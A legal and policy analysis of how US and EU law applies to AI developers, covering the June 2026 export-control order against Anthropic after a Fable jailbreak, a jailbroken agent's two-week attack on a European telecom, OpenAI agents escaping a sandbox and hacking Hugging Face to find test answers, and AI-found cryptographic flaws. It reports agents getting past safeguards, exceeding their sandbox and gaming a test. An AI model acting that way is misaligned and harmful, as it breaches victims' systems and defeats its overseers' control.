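Attacks by AI agents have revived the idea of a new liability law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to the question of who is responsible when AI systems do harm during testing. In the European Parliament in October, Socialist and Green members called for such a law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

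The Product Liability Directive mostly doesn't cover the testing and development of AI, because it applies only to products that are on the EU market or that a business has begun to use in the EU. It doesn't cover an experimental model that a developer runs only in its own data centre in California, for example. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development.

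## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used a private letter under export-control law to take two of the most capable AI models off the market in one evening. It had often used that law to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Product liability, by contrast, works through the courts and can take years.

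### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or letting any foreign person use it, including foreign employees in its own offices. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order.

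The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use both models. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, as it announced that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he cleared Mythos for more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign nationals on their staffs, and on Anthropic's, could use it too. He withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos remained available only to selected organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on which others could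 use it.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms are secret, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company offered the government early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the chance to test their safeguards before release, and staff and computing power for the tests.

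### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found one for Fable, and a report of it reached the government. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'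 triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases if it became the general standard. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

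Anthropic's account is better documented, but the company had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement did not mention the attack code, which the company acknowledged on 30 June. Anthropic considered the threat small, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling it overstated. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

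However, the comparison with weaker models addresses only part of the government's concern. An attacker who bypasses Haiku's safeguards gains Haiku's abilities, whereas Fable's safeguards restricted access to the abilities of one of the best hacking models in the world. Even a minor failure was therefore a reason to ask what a better jailbreak might release. Anthropic replies that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities, although it expects that someone eventually will.

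The government may also have had a concern unrelated to the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Export controls usually aim to prevent diversion, which means an item ending up with someone who shouldn't have it.

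Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model answers those instead.

### How a letter can control a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Three features of this system made the June order possible.

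1. The law controls knowledge as well as objects. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, even if nobody has written it down.
2. An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in Ohio shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has legally exported them to India. This is called a deemed export.
3. BIS can act without making a public rule. It normally publishes the items that need a licence in a list of more than 3,000 entries. But it can also send one company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once.

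BIS sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia. These letters usually concern particular buyers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for this fear. But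 a risk concerning a handful of countries is a weak reason to require a licence for, for example, a Canadian accountant. Lutnick also didn't identify the controlled items that the models are supposedly necessary for developing or using.

### Weights, outputs or any use

The order's legality depends on what Anthropic would have exported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a University of Minnesota law professor who used to advise the Justice Department on national security, distinguishes three possible targets.

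| Possible target | Who would need a licence to have it | Does export law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can get at the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Probably |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who get such an output | Arguably |
| Any remote use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law, because they are themselves technology that someone can transfer. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. A control on weights wouldn't have affected Fable's customers, who never receive them. It would mostly have hurt Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

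A more inventive reading is that the order controls dangerous outputs. Export law already covers some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so a model's instructions for building or using them could count as controlled technology. This reading would fit the government's stated fear. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick named the two models and no particular kind of output. It adds that the outputs did not exist yet, and that BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release of it. Moreover, a control on outputs would justify stopping all use only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

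The order, as Anthropic and Mayer Brown describe it, covered any use of Fable, and this is the hardest part to defend. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, not the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years.

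The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If a foreign lab can copy some of Fable's abilities by asking it millions of questions, access begins to resemble a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to how the regulations treat software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can be a deemed export, but giving them the finished program is not, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct some of the source code from it.

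The House of Representatives has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports at the time. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in June. The vote is good evidence that lawmakers believed BIS lacked the power, but it is not conclusive, because only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have.

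No court has settled the question. Anthropic did not sue, but Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, did so on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports.

BIS could have restricted some remote use under a separate, narrower rule, which forbids Americans to "support" certain foreign activities without a licence, including military intelligence work for some countries and the development of biological weapons. Support includes performing a service, so the government would not have to show that anything was exported. But the rule applies only to those activities, so BIS could hardly have used it to cut off everyone abroad.

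### Other powers the government could use

The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, ranks the existing powers it reviews by how useful they would probably be for overseeing frontier AI. It places export controls second and predicted new uses in the near future. These are its first six:

| Rank | Power | What it might do | Main limit |
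|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training and safety tests, or steer scarce chips to companies that meet conditions | The government has not used its power to allocate resources since the Cold War |
| 2 | Export controls | Require licences for sending models or chips abroad | Published software is generally exempt |
| 3 | Emergency powers, mainly over foreign transactions | Make foreign sales depend on safety checks | Exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights |
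| 4 | Conditions on federal contracts and grants | Require safe development from companies that take federal money | A developer can refuse the money |
| 5 | Consumer protection by the Federal Trade Commission | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices and settle for audits and safeguards | Poorly suited to weapons risks |
| 6 | Review of foreign investment | Block a foreign purchase of an AI company | Covers deals, not models |

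Laws on biological and chemical weapons come near the bottom of the memorandum's list, although such weapons are among the main fears about frontier AI. Those laws mostly govern people who make or possess weapons and pathogens.

The Defense Production Act comes first partly because its definition of "national defense" is so broad that presidents have used it in pandemics. The Act also protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Developers could use this protection to agree on common safety standards or a slower pace of training, and it would remove some of the legal doubt about cooperation between rivals that worried Friedman. But the renewal in force in 2024 ran only to September 2025, so any new use depends on a later extension.

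An is-informed letter works faster than any other power in the table. Directing chips away from a developer, for example, does not affect a model that is already running.

The exemption for published software leaves a large gap in export control. It generally covers software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, which would include many models with downloadable weights. The government could therefore restrict Fable, which Anthropic can switch off at any time, more easily than a downloadable model that nobody can recall. Extending the controls to published models would raise a First Amendment problem, because courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. According to the memorandum, the government would have a better case with weights, since they control what a computer does and no human can read them.

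### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

When the letter arrived, Anthropic was already in court with the government over a contract dispute. The memorandum had suggested that the government could use its purchasing power to make developers act more safely, but early in 2026 the Pentagon used that power against Anthropic, which wanted to keep restrictions on its model.

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses, and the company refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude's presence in military systems was a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).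 R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that no US company had received that designation before.

Two courts have since reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down a designation made under one procurement law, ruling that it was unconstitutional retaliation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

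The 2018 Act governs what the government and its contractors buy, so it gives the government no control over what a developer sells to others. The appeals court's ruling still matters for the export order because it shows how far judges may trust the government's judgment about a security risk. Judges usually defer less on what a statute means, so a future challenge would have a better chance arguing that using a model is not an export than arguing that the model is not dangerous.

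### Speed without a standard

The export order did better on the four tests than anything else in existing law. It bound the developer directly, took effect before any known harm, and amounted to a prohibition. Wilfully breaking the export rules carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. An FDA recall is slower, and no authority under NIS2 could have required the shutdown.

The department published no standard, however, so other developers can't tell what would bring them a similar letter. Several other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict any of them, though it may have had a good reason to treat Fable differently. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the ability that worried him was unique to one developer, what evidence he had,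 and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The department also skipped the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments normally give applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters don't need the same process, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that CAISI, not BIS, assesses the models. His answer left open whether the department had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies, which Lutnick's other legal ground requires. The four House members had also asked about this.

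A company that receives such a letter also has no clear way to contest it. The department promised no hearing or appeal, and the 2018 Act exempts most of its decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win. Each day offline costs the developer money, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. Anthropic got its models back online in 18 days by negotiating, while its legal fight over the Pentagon's designation was still unresolved in late November, more than eight months after Hegseth made it.

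Such bargaining can make developers safer. Anthropic improved a safeguard and agreed to more testing before release. But the shutdown took a strong tool away from people who used it to find and repair flaws. The agreement binds only Anthropic, and outsiders can't check whether the company is keeping it.

The export-control order also changed the meaning of the government's voluntary programme. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give officials access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It told officials to use a classified process to decide which models to cover, so the public may never learn the criteria.

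On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. No law required the restriction, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, concluded that the letter to Anthropic amounted to the mandatory approval system the president had disclaimed. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to replace such letters with a statute.

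A future letter might not force a developer to shut off a model for everyone. Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, and Anthropic shut off Fable worldwide only because it couldn't tell which users were which. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A developer that knows its users' nationality could comply with the next letter and keep serving Americans, including any who planned an attack.

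## Four incidents and scenarios tested against all these laws

The June order against Anthropic worked because an American company ran the model and could switch it off. In November 2026, security researchers described an attack by an AI agent that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A letter from the US Commerce Department would have done little to stop the attack. European law had more relevant rules, but almost all of them applied to the victims.

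### A two-week attack on a telecom company

An AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that use its data centre and cloud services. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that researchers at Malbear Labs came across the attacker's working files, which anyone on the internet could open. A prompt of about 78,000 characters told the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the 70 or so recovered transcripts contain no refusals. A human operator chose the network to attack, put three machines off limits and sent short messages such as "Go on", and the agent did the rest. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

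The transcripts show the agent taking dozens of sets of login details and data from a healthcare organisation's user directory. The agent also reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear did not say whether it had checked this claim with any victim.

Before the attack, NIS2 already required the company to manage its cyber risks, because the directive covers public telecom networks of any size. An authority could have inspected the company and found improvements to order without knowing anything about AI. The agent got in through a flaw that the maker, Cisco, had fixed in August, and then used flaws that had been public since 2013 and 2020. The database of patient records still had its default password.

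NIS2's 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines began only when the company became aware of the attack, so a company that notices nothing for two weeks has no duty to report during that time. Any covered hospital or business among the 13 hosted organisations had to report a significant incident of its own.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies because patient records are involved. An organisation that holds personal data must normally tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A hosting company must alert its client without undue delay. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), which discusses a different attack, concludes that these duties are the same when the intruder is an AI agent.

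Cisco may have had to report the exploited flaw too, under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Mascellino doesn't name the country. If it is one of the four states that the Commission took to court in July, its authority might have been unable to enforce NIS2 against the company. The GDPR would still apply, because it needs no national law to take effect.

The operator committed a crime under any member state's law. A 2013 EU directive requires every member state except Denmark to set a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison for illegal access to computer systems, and Denmark has its own law against hacking. The operator could not use the fact that software did the work as a defence, because they picked the target and told the agent to continue. Catching the operator would be harder. Malbear thought the evidence fitted someone of Chinese origin and did not link the attack to a government.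 If the operator is a Chinese citizen living in China, they could not be extradited, because China does not extradite its own nationals.

DeepSeek had far fewer duties than the company attacked with its model. It supplied the attacker, not the victim, so NIS2 did not require anyone to ask it about security. The new Product Liability Directive does not apply because the model was on the market before 9 December, and even if it did, it would not compensate patients for a loss of privacy. The telecom company could sue for negligence, arguing that a long prompt should not be enough to remove a model's safeguards. It would have to persuade a court that DeepSeek owed it a duty of care, and then probably enforce the judgment in China.

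It also matters who was running the model. DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models, and Mascellino doesn't say whether the operator used a downloaded copy or DeepSeek's own servers. DeepSeek could have noticed an attack run on its own servers and cut the operator off, but it could have done nothing about a downloaded copy once the attack began.

### Help towards a biological weapon

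Suppose a man in the United States with some laboratory training wants to make a biological weapon. He asks a frontier model why his work keeps failing, and its answer solves a problem that would otherwise have made him give up.

The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which implements a 1972 international treaty, applies to him directly. It makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess any biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison, even for an attempt. The ban isn't limited to a list of pathogens, so it covers new engineered organisms. Even if prosecutors can't prove that he planned an attack, he could face up to ten years in prison for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies.

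An attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime. Asking the model a question is probably not such a step, but buying materials for the crime could be. The ban therefore lets the police act before anyone falls ill, if they know about him.

Laboratories come under the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress strengthened in 2002 after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The programme covers several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture before holding any of them. The FBI checks the people who will have access, inspectors visit, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately. Possessing a listed agent without registering is itself a crime. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed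 virus, so a laboratory can't avoid them by assembling the virus from DNA.

A list works well for known pathogens but badly for new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US system cannot detect or respond to certain classes of threat because its tools have not kept up with the technology.

The man could order DNA from a commercial supplier. On 5 November 2026 the US government published a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Until then, screening was voluntary. A 2024 framework under President Biden would have tied screening to federal research money, but President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025.

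The new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from government-approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last applying in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, quotes several American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but pointed out that suppliers need not screen sequences shorter than 50 base pairs and that only researchers with federal funding have to comply.

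The man in this example has no federal grant, so the policy places no duty on him. It helps only if the supplier he chooses screens every customer, which Esvelt hopes approved suppliers will do. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new machines but only encourages makers to buy back those already in laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to run the system and may not get the money for it.

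The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons risks, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could extend screening to all buyers and that a suitable text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual agreement between the two parties and support from industry, but expects congressional gridlock. She thinks American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

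Unlike any rule about models, screening works the same way whether the man used a frontier model, a downloaded one or a textbook. It is the nearest thing to hardening the target for biological weapons, and it is cheap because far fewer companies make DNA than use it. Gronvall still regards it as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise sets out separate measures for detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and responding to it in case prevention fails.

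None of these laws requires the developer to test its model for this ability or build it to refuse. The developer would be criminally liable only if people there knew what the man intended. A 1999 statute, for example, punishes anyone who teaches another person to make a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that the person plans to use it in a violent federal crime. A company whose model automatically answers millions of people doesn't know what any one of them plans. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack when they had given the terrorist group the same service as everyone else.

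If the developer's monitoring flags the conversation and an employee reads it, continuing to help the man would then risk prosecution, and negligence would be much easier to prove to a jury. Yet no general federal law would require the company to call the FBI. Federal law allows online providers to hand over users' messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. It requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but there is no equivalent duty for weapons.

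If the man were abroad, the export rule against supporting biological weapons work could apply to an American developer, but that rule also depends largely on what the developer knew. The Commerce Department could also send a letter like the one Anthropic received, but only if officials had discovered the ability and decided to act on it.

After an attack, survivors could sue the developer for negligence or, in the EU, for a defective product. They would have a better chance of proving the model's role than most victims of misuse, because the police would probably have the man's chat history. They would still face the arguments that the crime was not foreseeable and that information is not a product. The damages could be many times what the company is worth.

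### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face had no human attacker. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Some 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents five days later.

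Hugging Face had familiar breach-notification duties. All 50 US states require a company to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and login credentials. When Hugging Face announced the breach, it had told law enforcement and was still checking whether customer data was among what they reached.

General law required much less of OpenAI. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) finds no broad US duty on developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Securities and Exchange Commission rules give public companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident that matters to investors, but cover only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. State breach laws apply to whoever held the exposed data, in this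 case Hugging Face. CISA's reporting rule had not taken effect.

#### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

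The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In Arnold and Llerena's analysis, the agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increased risk is the hardest condition to show, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. They conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report.

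Their best objection is that the statutes assume the wrong order of events. A developer often can't tell whether an incident points to a catastrophe until someone has investigated, but the report is meant to start the investigation. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that even when a report is due, the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

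#### The EU AI Act's "serious incident"

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The definition is in Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

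1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why this definition fits frontier models poorly. Legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not adapt it when they later added the rules on general-purpose models. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack, and "property" seems to mean physical property, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

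The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, giving cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights as examples. A code of practice that OpenAI signed requires a report when a model's involvement leads to such a breach, even indirectly. LawAI thinks this covers a model that attacks someone else, because a model that copies its own weights is acting, not just suffering an attack. The argument is good, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not help much either, because it covers only high-risk AI systems under a separate article, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes.

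The AI Act may also not have applied to the models at all. It generally covers models on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system, so it fits an escape poorly.

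LawAI answers that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If Sol brought the incident within the Act, a report that left out the internal model would hardly have contained the relevant information. This argument works for the July incident only because OpenAI happened to release Sol before the break-in. An attack by unreleased models alone would be much harder to bring within the Act.

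OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but its conduct elsewhere suggests that the duty to report is too uncertain to rely on. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. OpenAI did not report that incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health website. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so the threat of punishment was weak in all three cases.

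The definition fits the other two cases better. A biological attack would count once it killed someone, but a conversation that helped a would-be attacker would not. The theft of patient records from the telecom company's customers might count if it involved a breach of data protection duties, which protect a fundamental right. DeepSeek would then have to report it if the Act treats its model as having systemic risk and the company knew about the attack.

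#### Who answers for the agents

OpenAI may also have broken criminal law. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access to a computer without permission. The agents clearly had no permission, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. LawAI thinks the statute arguably applies, and wants prosecutors to try using it and Congress to amend it to cover developers who recklessly let their agents break in. Merken and Scarcella expect prosecutors would have to argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Whether the statute applies would also matter to other developers such as Anthropic, which has reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

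Before the attack, no US or EU statute set a standard for OpenAI's sandbox. The closest standard was the general duty of reasonable care in negligence. Hugging Face can sue on that basis, and California already has a suit under its own laws.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every program that uses the affected cryptography. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to resist future quantum computers, did not have the same weaknesses. They had told the US government promptly and were withholding their methods.

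Three US agencies spoke first, announcing on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or explained whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

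No published law appears to have required the companies to tell the government. Merken and Scarcella's account of US law leaves out this kind of event, an alarming new ability that has not yet hurt anyone. The state laws and the AI Act require reports of incidents, as would CISA's proposed rule, and a mathematical discovery is not an incident. The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't help either, because there is no sign that anyone is exploiting these weaknesses.

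Staying silent wouldn't have exposed the developer to much tort liability either. American courts generally impose no duty to warn strangers about a danger one didn't create, and these weaknesses have always existed. A developer might have to warn its own customers if its products relied on the weak methods. The NIS2 rule on significant cyber threats could impose a similar duty on a developer that counts as a cloud provider. Neither duty would require the developer to tell a government what the model can do.

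Anthropic may have been an exception because of the deal that ended the June export controls, but the terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they covered a discovery like this one. OpenAI has no publicly known deal of this kind. The voluntary scheme in President Trump's June executive order might have been another route, but Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had still not published the resulting framework.

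The law didn't clearly require secrecy either. Export rules control some technology for defeating encryption, so showing the methods to foreign colleagues could require a licence. But those rules generally exempt published research, and a company that wanted to publish would have a strong First Amendment argument based on the encryption cases of the 1990s. On 30 November, Anthropic had put other cryptographic results online, which outside experts judged interesting but harmless to cryptography in use. The companies could largely decide for themselves whether to publish the dangerous results too.

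One statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, did make it easier for them to come forward. Its legal protection probably covers reports of a flaw in an encryption method, though the Act was due to expire six days after the announcement.

Even after the companies told the government, the public had no right to know. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose or keep secret the security flaws it finds, and it places no duties on companies. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also asks whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, already knew about the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did.

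Those who use the cryptography must act now. The NSA has told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the post-quantum standards, and CISA could order civilian agencies to do the same. NIS2, DORA and the FDA's cybersecurity rules require organisations to keep up with known threats, so examiners can start asking operators, banks and device makers for their migration plans.

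Those duties are harder to enforce while the details are secret. In its statement of 3 December, NIST named no algorithms but promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. A hospital can't easily decide which systems to replace first if nobody will tell it which are weak. Soghoian worries that organisations will rush the change and take down important systems. But naming the weak methods would help attackers find the same results, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

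### The laws against the four cases

In the table, a law reaches the developer if it could make the company act or pay because of what its model did or can do. "Others only" means the law binds only someone else, such as the victim, the user or a supplier. "Arguably" marks a reading that a court could reject. The table shows the law as of early December 2026 and assumes each case has links to both the US and the EU.

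| Law | Telecom attack | Biological weapon | Hugging Face attack | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | Others only | Silent | Developer, arguably | Others only |
| CISA's powers | Silent | Silent | Silent | Others only |
| FDA rules | Silent | Silent | Silent | Others only |
| Bank guidance and DORA | Silent | Silent | Silent | Others only |
| US tort law | Developer, arguably | Developer, arguably | Developer | Silent |
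| EU Product Liability Directive | Silent | Developer, arguably | Silent | Silent |
| US export controls | Silent | Developer, if officials send a letter | Developer, if officials send a letter | Developer, if officials send a letter |
| Hacking laws | Others only | Silent | Developer, arguably | Silent |
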